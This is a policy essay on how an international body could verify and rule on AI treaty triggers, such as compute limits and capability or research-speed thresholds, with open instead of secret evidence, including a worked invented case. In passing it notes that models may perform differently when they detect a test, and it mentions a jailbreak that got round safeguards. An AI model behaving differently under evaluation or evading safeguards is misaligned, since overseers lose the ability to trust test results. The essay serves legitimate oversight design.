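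Imad Al-Khawaja was a doctor accused of indecently assaulting two patients. One of them died before the trial, and prosecutors read out her statement. The judges found the trial fair, mainly because two friends confirmed that she had told them about the assault and because the other patient, who did testify, described something very similar. Ali Tahery was convicted of a stabbing based on the statement of the only witness who claimed to have seen it. That witness was too frightened to appear in court. The judges found Tahery's trial unfair because nothing else tested the statement well enough.

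Both men had heard every word of the statements and could contradict them. The judgment therefore does not support convicting anyone on a statement they have never heard, but its distinction between the two cases is still useful. If independent open evidence supports the worker's account, the advocate can check the account against it. Without such evidence, the advocate can only look for flaws in the account itself.

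### Relying on undisclosed material

The strongest argument for basing a finding on undisclosed material is that all the other responses may fail while people are in danger. The deciders can at least read the material and ask the intelligence service hard questions, which is better than taking its word. But however careful they are, they cannot know how the accused government would have responded to it.

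Article 105 of the rules of the EU's General Court (2024) sets out a procedure for this situation. It covers material whose disclosure would harm the security of the EU or its member states, or their international relations.

1. The party that wants to rely on the material gives it to the judges separately, with reasons for keeping it from the other side.
2. The judges decide whether it is relevant and really confidential. If it is relevant but not confidential, they ask the party to let the other side see it. If the party refuses, they return the material and ignore it.
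3. If it is both relevant and confidential, they look for a compromise, such as a summary of its essential content. The party has two weeks to withdraw the material instead.
4. If the undisclosed material is essential to the ruling, the judges may rely on it as far as strictly necessary. They must take into account that the other side could not respond.

The General Court adopted the procedure in 2015. According to *EU Closed Evidence by Stealth* (Abazi and Eckes, 2018), it did so because EU courts kept annulling counter-terrorism sanctions when governments would not show them the evidence. The court added *security rules applicable to information or material* (2016) to protect what governments handed over.

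Abazi and Eckes object that the last step lets judges rely on material without giving the other side even the gist that the European Court of Human Rights requires. They accept that the limits on the judges are necessary but do not think these limits make up for the missing gist. *Closed evidence in EU courts*, an article on the same procedure, also finds that the procedure breaches the European Convention on Human Rights when judges keep even the essence of the evidence from the other side. The withdrawal right also requires judges to disregard material they have already read, which the experiments with American judges suggest they would often fail to do.

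The court has apparently made little or no use of this power. Filpo, then a legal secretary at the General Court, wrote in *Evidence standards in the judicial review of restrictive measures* (2019) that the court had not yet applied article 105. There seems to be no record of later use.

The Council can often support a listing without secret information. Filpo explains that it need not prove facts the listed person does not dispute, and that judges accept presumptions and indirect evidence, particularly where a civil war makes direct evidence hard to get. According to WorldECR's *Can the EU Council designate based on open-source data?* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed in January 2025 that the Council may also rely on open sources such as Wikipedia.

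Article 105 is also demanding for governments. Filpo notes that the Council cannot base sanctions on a member state's information if that state will not let the EU courts see it.

An inspectorate could copy the first three steps of article 105 and leave out the fourth. If the service will not let it disclose even a usable gist, the secret material could support a short closure of Building 7, with an advocate arguing against it, but could not support a finding. Some guilty governments would escape a finding, but they would still face a closure while the danger seemed urgent, and the inspectorate could keep looking for evidence that it can show them.

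## What secret information about AI training could be replaced by open evidence

No international body makes trigger rulings yet, and the governments that would have to create one have mostly agreed to keep talking. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but they did set up a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as also promising a direct channel for AI incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. A minister told MPs on 3 December that Britain's prime minister had called for an international agreement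 around four guardrails (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*).

The US or Chinese government could use the incident channel to pass on a tip about a company in the other country, but nobody would be responsible for deciding whether the tip was true. A body with that responsibility would need evidence it could show to the company and its government. Whether it could get that evidence would depend on what the tip contains and what kind of trigger the company has allegedly met.

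### Five kinds of tip

Suppose an intelligence service tells such a body that a foreign company has met a trigger. The service may have watched the company's data centre, obtained records of its chip purchases, talked to an employee, intercepted the results of an internal test or stolen a copy of the model.

| Secret lead | Replacement evidence | Access needed | Does a trace survive deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
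| Satellite and power data | Commercial images, electricity bills, meters on site | None for images; the power company or the site for the rest | The building does; past power use only if somebody recorded it |
| Chip records | Suppliers' sales records, a count of the chips | Suppliers and the data centre | Yes, in suppliers' records, even if the owner moves the chips |
| An insider's account | Interviews with other staff, computer logs, a rerun of the work | Staff and the company's systems | People remember, but logs can disappear |
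| Intercepted test results | A new test of the same model | The model, without its safeguards | Only if a copy of the model survives |
| A copied model | A match with the developer's own copy, then tests of that copy | The developer's copy, or a fingerprint of it | The stolen copy does, but its origin may be hard to prove |

Secret information about chips is unusually easy to replace with suppliers' records, because so few companies make the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes a machine needed to produce them. The accused company cannot easily alter its suppliers' records. But the main suppliers are in the United States or in places with close ties to it,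 so China might distrust those records. Inspectors could address this by counting the chips in the data centre.

An insider's account is harder to replace without exposing the insider. If inspectors ask to interview one engineer, the company will guess who talked. Interviewing everyone on the team takes longer but makes the source harder to identify. Inspectors could also ask for the logs of a particular training run, though a very precise request might also identify the source.

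A stolen model has no real equivalent in the nuclear and chemical cases. A model consists of numbers in computer files, so a spy can take a perfect copy, which nobody could do with a chemical plant. But the spy's intelligence service could also fabricate evidence by training its copy further until it did something the original could not, much as it could plant uranium in a warehouse.

When developers finish training a large model, they could give the body its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file. If a stolen copy matched the fingerprint, the body would know that nobody had altered the copy, even if the developer had since deleted the original. A mismatch would prove much less, because either the service or the developer might have cheated.

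Even with a perfect match, the body still needs consent from the service that provided the stolen copy. Under a lead-only rule, that copy remains the service's material, so the body could use it to decide what to test for but would have to run the decisive test on the developer's own copy. If the developer has deleted its copy, the body needs the service's permission to show the stolen one, and the service may prefer to keep secret how it got access.

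### Compute limits

A compute limit caps the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, want governments to forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). They would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

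The total for a training run is easy to estimate:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming that training achieves half the chips' top speed. They would therefore put nearly every cluster of more than 16 such chips under monitoring. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would pass the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

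A photograph of such a data centre shows that its owner could break the limit, but not whether the owner did. Electricity records have a similar weakness. If they show that all 10,000 chips ran for ten days, the chips could have done at most about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training at that rate. But the records might look much the same if the chips had been answering customers' questions with an existing model, which the agreement would allow.

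The evidence is much better if inspectors are there before the run starts. Scher and colleagues list several methods:

- inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- monitoring features built into the chips
- reruns of work that the operator has declared

The reruns come closest to letting the accused repeat a laboratory test. The operator declares what the chips did, inspectors rerun some of that work, and both sides can compare the results. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Chips that report securely on their own use don't exist yet, and Scher and colleagues think they could take two to five years to develop.

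Secret information would matter most for finding undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A secret tip may therefore be the only way to find a small undeclared cluster. Once inspectors get inside, they can easily replace the tip with open evidence by counting the chips. If the agreement bans undeclared clusters outright, the count is enough to prove a breach, and nobody has to show what the chips were used for.

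### Capability triggers

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Chips and electricity bills cannot show whether a model has that ability. An intercepted file might record nine successes in ten attempts, but the body would have to test the model to get its own evidence.

Testers need the version of the model used in the intercepted test, because the company may have changed the model since. They also need it without the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests, along with similar tools and enough computing power. At present companies can often refuse access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model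 for testing.

Models may perform differently when they detect a test, and testers may fail to find the instructions or tools that bring out an ability. A test that doesn't find an ability is therefore weaker evidence than one that does. Suppose that, leaving the tip aside, the body thinks a model has a 10% chance of having the forbidden ability. A test brings out the ability in half of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 1% of those that don't. A positive result raises the chance to about 85%, while a negative one lowers it only to about 5%.

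Deleting a model is also a more serious problem than demolishing a site was for the IAEA. Uranium particles survived the demolition at Varamin, but a thoroughly deleted model leaves nothing to test. The company might be able to retrain it from the same code and data, but that would mean deliberately building the model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

A treaty could instead require developers to keep a sealed copy of every large model for a fixed period. If a copy went missing, the body could prove that breach without knowing what the model could do. But stored copies could be stolen, and thieves would most want the most dangerous models. A developer could split the copy into encrypted parts and give one to the body, so that neither could open it alone.

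### Results that stay closed

In the nuclear and chemical cases, secrecy mostly protected a person or a way of gathering intelligence. Capability tests raise a different problem, because the full record of a model breaking into a network may also show other people how to break into similar networks. Publishing that record would be dangerous even if the inspectors had run the test themselves, had no source to protect, and had the provider's consent.

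Evidence about training methods is sensitive for a similar reason. Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids governments from sharing or publishing banned research, including some ways of making general-purpose models more capable. The body could hardly prove a breach of that article by sending every member a description of the method, because that would share the banned research.

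Their precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear subjects secret by default, whoever produced it. People call such information "born secret". The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The question came up in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped its case before the Supreme Court could rule.

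An accused company may still be able to answer evidence that the public can't see. If the evidence is a dangerous test result, the company already has the model, so its staff can watch the test, read the full record and repeat the attempt. For the company, the result is a proper replacement for secret information, which makes it much less troubling than an anonymous tip.

If a ruling about one company stops training at every company, the others will want to know why, but they are also the ones who could most easily copy a training method. The body could publish the task, the number of attempts and the success rate while keeping the instructions and the record confidential. Each government could also send a few vetted experts to watch a rerun. They would have to leave their notes behind, and the group would have to be small because they would still remember what they saw.

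### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for governments that don't trust each other. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it, and a technical body would run inspections. The draft also supports both countries' own information gathering.

Article X, which covers intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, allows an inspection on "credible information", a sensibly low standard for a lead. But it also appears to require consensus on the council, which would let the United States or China veto an inspection of itself. The low standard would then help mainly against countries without a seat on the council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, excludes the accused country from the vote.

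Article X also appears to pass everything the technical body collects to the United States and China unfiltered. The two governments would insist on something like this if they trusted nobody else to read the raw data. But they also rule on breaches, and by then they would have seen every tip, including those that inspectors could never confirm. A filter team would therefore be of little use.

Under Article XI, the council determines whether the treaty has been broken. The article doesn't seem to set a standard of proof or exclude secret information. Article XII then allows protective action on "credible evidence", which Scher and colleagues write might eventually mean destroying the chips of a country that keeps violating the agreement. "Credible evidence" sounds stricter than "credible information", but a government could easily decide that its own intelligence report satisfies both. Credible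 information is enough for an inspection, but the drafters should require evidence that the accused country has seen and had a chance to answer before its data centres are destroyed.

Article VII handles missing evidence better by requiring owners to switch off their chips if the technical body cannot confirm that they are doing only permitted work. Inspectors must then check that the chips stay off. The body only has to explain openly which check failed, without showing that anyone broke the compute limit. The IAEA has similarly reported that it could not verify a country's declarations, but Article VII attaches a clear consequence to such a finding. An innocent operator may temporarily lose the use of expensive chips, but can regain it by making the check possible.

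The interviews proposed in Article IX would be weaker evidence. American and Chinese officials would question people who have worked on restricted research, and an official from each person's home government might sit in to prevent misconduct. An engineer is unlikely to describe a secret government project in front of such an official.

Other proposals leave some of the same questions open. Scher and colleagues support tracking chips and checking their use, citing a 2025 report on verification by Harack and colleagues at Oxford. Such checks provide good evidence of whether developers are complying with a compute limit, but they don't show what a finished model can do. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Somebody would have to measure that speed, and the companies hold most of the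 evidence.

A compute limit by itself might also miss this kind of progress. Scher and colleagues thought it was easier to check whether somebody was training a new model than whether an existing model was doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they did not consider the second problem urgent, because it wasn't clear that existing models could speed up such research much, but that judgment is now out of date.

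### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

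METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic used this right to redact "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and said that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to state whether they depended significantly on the redacted information.

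The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

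Suppose a treaty set a trigger at twice the earlier speed. The public figures could not settle whether Anthropic had met it, because the interval extends well below and well above 2. If the trigger counted only the acceleration due to AI, which is 80% of the increase, the factor would be about 1.7, making it less likely that Anthropic had met the trigger. A body that ruled against Anthropic would have to rely on the redacted evidence, and METR warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

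This is nearly the reverse of Building 7, because here the accused party knows everything and the outsiders lack the information. Anthropic could answer every point in the full report, but a rival that had to stop training because of it could not, nor could a foreign government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but readers can't judge how much weight to give a case they haven't seen.

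An earlier document shows why an outsider should read the full file. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

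The public sentence was defensible, but it made a close call sound clearer than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but still thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A trigger body could run into the same problem if it let a company summarize its own evidence.

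A committee of British MPs has asked to see the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that having a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from the people whose job is to scrutinise it.

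A trigger body could build on that fair distinction. It could have the right to read everything and let a second evaluator, chosen by another government, examine the same data separately. If both reached the same conclusion, other countries would not have to rely on one organisation's word. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and every such report should include one.

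Redactions don't always matter this much. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. The companies may find it easier to publish evidence about how their models misbehave than evidence about how they make models better. If so, a trigger based on the speed of research will be among the hardest to rule on openly.

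### The two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026).

The government did not publish the order at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Outsiders know its grounds only from Anthropic and from copies of the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's legal basis as an export regulation and a power that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.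 Reuters saw a copy in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic said that officials had a different concern, a reported "jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The Standing reports that the letter gave no details of the method. The two concerns may be connected, since a foreign service might want to use a jailbreak, but the government had not shown the public evidence for either.

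Officials also had few others check their reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the move and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The department eased the order within weeks. In late June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 after assessing "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It soon lifted the remaining controls. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, and to cooperate with the government. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

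A trigger body could quite easily have replaced one of these grounds, the reported jailbreak, with its own evidence. It could have given the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, tried it on the model with the company's staff present, and published how often it worked without revealing the method. Nobody would have needed to know who found it. The fear about foreign military intelligence is a forecast of what other governments might do, so any evidence for it would probably come from spying on them, and no test of the model could replace that evidence. Governments drafting a trigger could avoid this problem by tying the trigger to what a model does in a test and leaving the question of who might misuse the model to their own export laws.

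## A trigger ruling worked through from tip to decision

This case and its numbers are invented. A treaty requires developers to stop training more capable models once any model can automate most AI research. An independent panel rules on whether a model has met this trigger, and it must be at least 90% sure. An intelligence service secretly tells the treaty body that a foreign developer has an unreleased model that meets the trigger.

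The invented treaty needs a definition that inspectors can test. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" for a similar milestone. A company has reached it, roughly, when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. This definition conveys the idea well, but inspectors could not check it because no company will ever face that choice. The treaty's test is instead whether a model can do, without human help, more than half of the research tasks that a leading developer's staff did in the past year.

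### From the tip to the inspection

On day 1 the service hands over the record of a meeting where the developer's head of research described what the model could do. Two intake officers read it and mark every page as a lead. They ask whether the service has its own source, and it says yes. They also note that three companies in the service's country compete with the developer. The service agrees to let an outside reviewer read the record after the ruling, but it will not let the panel read it at any point.

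The panel starts from odds of 1 to 19, or a 5% chance that the model meets the trigger. This figure comes from the estimates it publishes every three months for each leading developer, based only on public information, so nobody can adjust the starting odds to suit a tip. The estimates need frequent updates because informed opinion can shift quickly. Before METR reported on Anthropic's research in November 2026, the most bullish forecaster in Lifland's group gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Within days of the report, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

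By day 3 the intake officers have decided that such a tip is ten times as likely if the model meets the trigger as if it does not. That raises the chance that the model meets the trigger to 34%. Suppose a wasted inspection does 10 units of harm, mainly by exposing trade secrets, and a missed trigger does 100. An inspection is then justified if the chance is above about 9%, and 34% is well above that.

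The officers send the treaty's council a request that names the developer, the model and the clause but doesn't mention the meeting. The council could stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it does not. On day 4 the body notifies the developer and its government, and orders the developer to keep every copy of the model and all its research logs. Inspectors arrive on day 6 and record the model's digital fingerprint.

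### The tests and the developer's reply

From day 8 to day 28, testers who have not seen the tip test three models identified only by code numbers. One is the suspected model, and the other two are older and clearly fall short of the trigger. Before they start, the testers seal a record of the pass mark, the tools and the number of attempts each model will get. They then give each model 60 research tasks from unpublished projects that human researchers recently finished. Only the suspected model passes.

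Suppose 80% of models that meet the trigger would pass this test, and only 2% of models that do not meet it would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model meets the trigger by 40.

| What somebody counts | Odds that the model meets the trigger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The tip alone | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| The tests alone | 40 to 19 | 68% |
| The tip and the tests | 400 to 19 | 95% |
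| The tests and the research logs | 200 to 19 | 91% |

The case now looks settled to the intake officers, who put the probability at 95%. The panel cannot rule because it has only the open file, which supports a probability of 68%.

On day 29 the developer receives the tasks, the model's answers and the scoring, and has two weeks to reply. It objects that a few tasks resembled material in the model's training data. The testers drop those tasks and the model still passes. The developer also says test tasks are tidier than real research, where somebody first has to work out which question is worth asking.

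This second objection is a good one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model could therefore pass a tidy test well before it could automate most real research. If 10% of models that fall short would pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 8, and the tests alone raise the chance to just 30%.

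The testers in this case took their tasks from real projects, which answers part of the objection. But they would struggle to show that the error rate is as low as 2%. To be 95% confident of that, they would have to test about 150 models that fall short and see none of them pass. With 30 such models and no false passes, they could rule out only error rates above about 10%. The 80% figure has even less support, because nobody has a collection of models known to have met the trigger. A real panel would probably have to use a factor well below 40.

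### The second line of evidence

The inspectors next pick 200 of the developer's recent experiments at random and use the research logs to check who planned, ran and analysed each one. In most of them, no human did anything after the first instruction. Suppose this result is five times as likely if the model meets the trigger as if it doesn't. The odds that the model meets the trigger then rise to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91%.

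METR saw records of this kind at Anthropic. They included the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up research, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Because the logs record real work, they also make up for the main weakness of the tests. The developer wrote them before it knew of any inspection, and the service could have altered them only by breaking into the developer's systems.

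On day 50 the panel rules that the model has met the trigger. If the logs were worth a factor of 4 instead of 5, the chance would be only 89% and the panel would make no ruling. Nobody can measure such factors that precisely, so the panel should publish a range for each and say whether its ruling holds across those ranges.

The standard matters as much as the evidence. The tests alone would have met a standard of two thirds. By the earlier formula for comparing harms, a 90% standard makes sense only if a wrong ruling does nine times as much harm as a missed trigger. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they would be unlikely to accept that ratio. The argument for 90% is that a wrong ruling stops lawful work at many companies and might drive governments out of the treaty, and no trigger would then bind them.

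If negotiators find that the 90% standard cannot be met in practice, they should lower it openly instead of using secret information to meet it. Under a lower standard, the developer can still respond to all the evidence against it.

### If the developer refuses access

Suppose the developer refuses to let the inspectors in when they arrive on day 6. An innocent developer might also refuse, because an unreleased model may be the most valuable thing it owns. At the refusal rates assumed for Building 7 (90% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent), a refusal raises the chance that the developer is guilty only from 5% to 14%.

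As at Building 7, the inspectors can make the offer easier to accept. They can run the tests on the developer's own machines, with its staff watching, and take no copy away. If only 5% of innocent developers would refuse this offer, a refusal raises the chance to 49%. To reach 90% on a refusal alone, the panel would have to believe that fewer than about one in 190 innocent developers would refuse. It could not honestly believe that, especially as the developer's government may be the one keeping the inspectors out.

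So the panel should not rule that the model has met the trigger. The treaty can instead make the refusal a separate breach, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea, and give it a narrower consequence. The developer would have to stop training and stop using the model for research until it let the inspectors in. A trigger ruling would also stop other companies, and the developer could not end it by admitting the inspectors.

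A rival government could still send a false tip to force the developer to choose between showing its model and shutting down. Testing on the developer's own machines makes that choice easier, but inspectors would still learn how good the model is. They would need to be under a duty of confidentiality with real penalties, and they should tell the service that sent the tip nothing except the ruling.

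### If the model is gone

In another version, the developer lets the inspectors in on day 6 and tells them that it has deleted the model. The date of the deletion matters a great deal. Developers may delete old versions for ordinary reasons, so a deletion before the notice on day 4 is weak evidence of guilt. If 30% of guilty developers and 15% of innocent ones would have deleted the model by then, the chance that this one is guilty rises only to about 10%.

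A deletion after the order to preserve the model is much more suspicious. If 30% of guilty developers would do this, and 1% of innocent ones would do it through carelessness, the chance of guilt rises to 61%. If the research logs survive and again multiply the odds by 5, the chance rises to 89%, and anyone who has read the tip will be strongly tempted to round that up.

The panel should resist, and can rule instead that the developer destroyed evidence. The penalty for that can be severe, since deletion would otherwise be the easiest way to escape a trigger ruling. The body could also require the developer to submit its next large model for testing before anyone uses it.

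If the model really is gone, it can no longer do research, which removes part of the danger. But a deleted file, unlike a demolished building, may have a copy on another disk, and no inspection can rule that out. The developer may also have used the model to design a successor, which inspectors could still test.

### How far the models move during an inspection

Fifty days is quick. An inspection under the test-ban treaty can last 60 days, or up to 130 if the treaty's council extends it. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, even though Anthropic was cooperating.

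*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. At that pace, the best models' time horizons would grow as follows.

| Period | Length | Growth in time horizons |
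|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period for new models | 14 days | 9% |
| A one-month halt | 30 days | 21% |
| The invented case, from tip to ruling | 50 days | 37% |
| METR's work at Anthropic | 77 days | 63% |
| The longest test-ban inspection | 130 days | 128% |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and none of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even at the slow end of that range, time horizons double in about 120 days, so a 130-day inspection would still take longer than one doubling. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the estimate.

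The time horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. A treaty with a trigger set in hours could therefore take effect four months early or late because of measurement error alone.

A slow inspection does not make the evidence about the tested model out of date, because the fingerprint identifies which version the testers examined. But if the model can automate most AI research, the developer could spend 130 days using it to help build its successor, and the panel would then be ruling on a model that no longer matters.

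### A halt that lapses

The main answer to this problem is a short halt based on the tip. On day 4 the body would order the developer to stop using the model for research and to stop training a successor for 30 days. Using the harm figures from the temporary closure of Building 7, such a halt makes sense when the chance is above about 17%, and the tip has raised it to 34%.

Many real tips would be unreliable. When Blix's inspectors followed tips in Iraq, they found something at only 7% to 10% of the sites. A tip from an intelligence service with that record could justify an inspection at most.

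The halt lapses on day 34 unless open evidence has appeared by then. In this case the tests finish on day 28 and bring the open file to 68%, so the body can extend the halt until the ruling. From then on, the halt rests on evidence that the developer has seen and can answer.

If the model had failed the tests, the halt should lapse even for somebody who trusts the service. A model that meets the trigger fails the tests 20% of the time, and one that does not fails them 98% of the time. A failure therefore lowers the chance that the model meets the trigger to about 1% on the open file and about 10% with the tip, both below 17%. If the developer refuses access, the model has not failed the tests, so the clock should stop until the inspectors get in.

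The obvious way to abuse a tip is to use it to slow a rival. While one developer pauses for 30 days, its competitors' time horizons grow by about a fifth, and the service in this case comes from a country with three competitors, so governments would have reason to be suspicious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to slow or restrain China. Officials in Beijing could easily see an American tip as one of them.

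Article IV, paragraph 2 of the test-ban treaty requires verification to rest on objective information and forbids members to abuse their right to verify. Such abuse is hard to prove, because an intelligence service that will not name its source can always say that it believed the source.

Keeping a record of each service's tips is a slow way to detect abuse. If honest tips of this quality are right 34% of the time, an honest service has a 28% chance of being wrong three times in a row. The body would need perhaps ten false tips before it could confidently call the pattern abuse, and by then it could have ordered ten halts.

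A better safeguard is to require that when a government's tip leads to a halt, the leading developers in its own country stop comparable work for the same 30 days. A government that only wanted an advantage would gain nothing, while one that really feared the model might accept these terms. The rule would also discourage some honest tips, and it would not restrain a government that has no AI companies of its own. The treaty should therefore also limit each developer to one such halt a year, unless there is open evidence against that developer.

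That limit also applies to renewals. Twelve 30-day halts add up to nearly a year, in which the competitors' time horizons would grow about tenfold at the current pace. The developer would be too far behind to compete, though no one had ruled against it. As with the closure of Building 7, the old tip should not be used to prolong a halt, so the panel should judge any extension on the open file alone.

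Even a single halt may look like a verdict. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic went public in November. A listed company would probably have to tell its investors about a halt, and some would sell before day 34. With each halt, the body should say publicly that it has made no finding, and it should announce the end as prominently as the start.

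### Waiting periods for everyone

Amodei's plan avoids much of this difficulty because it involves no accusation. The essay outlines American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

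The speed limit would be a waiting period after a developer trains a frontier model, during which it could not use that model to improve future frontier models. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now, which Amodei says it may lengthen. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no safety incident caused this delay, and that it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. A halt may therefore do less harm than the lost time would suggest, although a company can plan for a delay it chooses itself.

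A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cover all 50 days of the invented case. The developer could not use the model to build a successor while the testers worked, and the body would not need to order a halt based on the tip. A 14-day period would be too short even for the tests, which took three weeks.

Critics also think 14 days is far too short to serve its purpose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waiting periods would total 84 days. Amodei answers that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next one. That is true, but at the current pace time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks.

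Evaluators inside the company would give the panel open evidence from the start, because they could routinely test an unreleased model before any intelligence service had heard of it. Amodei says that Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. The intake officers must not tell these evaluators about a tip, or the evaluators' next report might partly repeat it.

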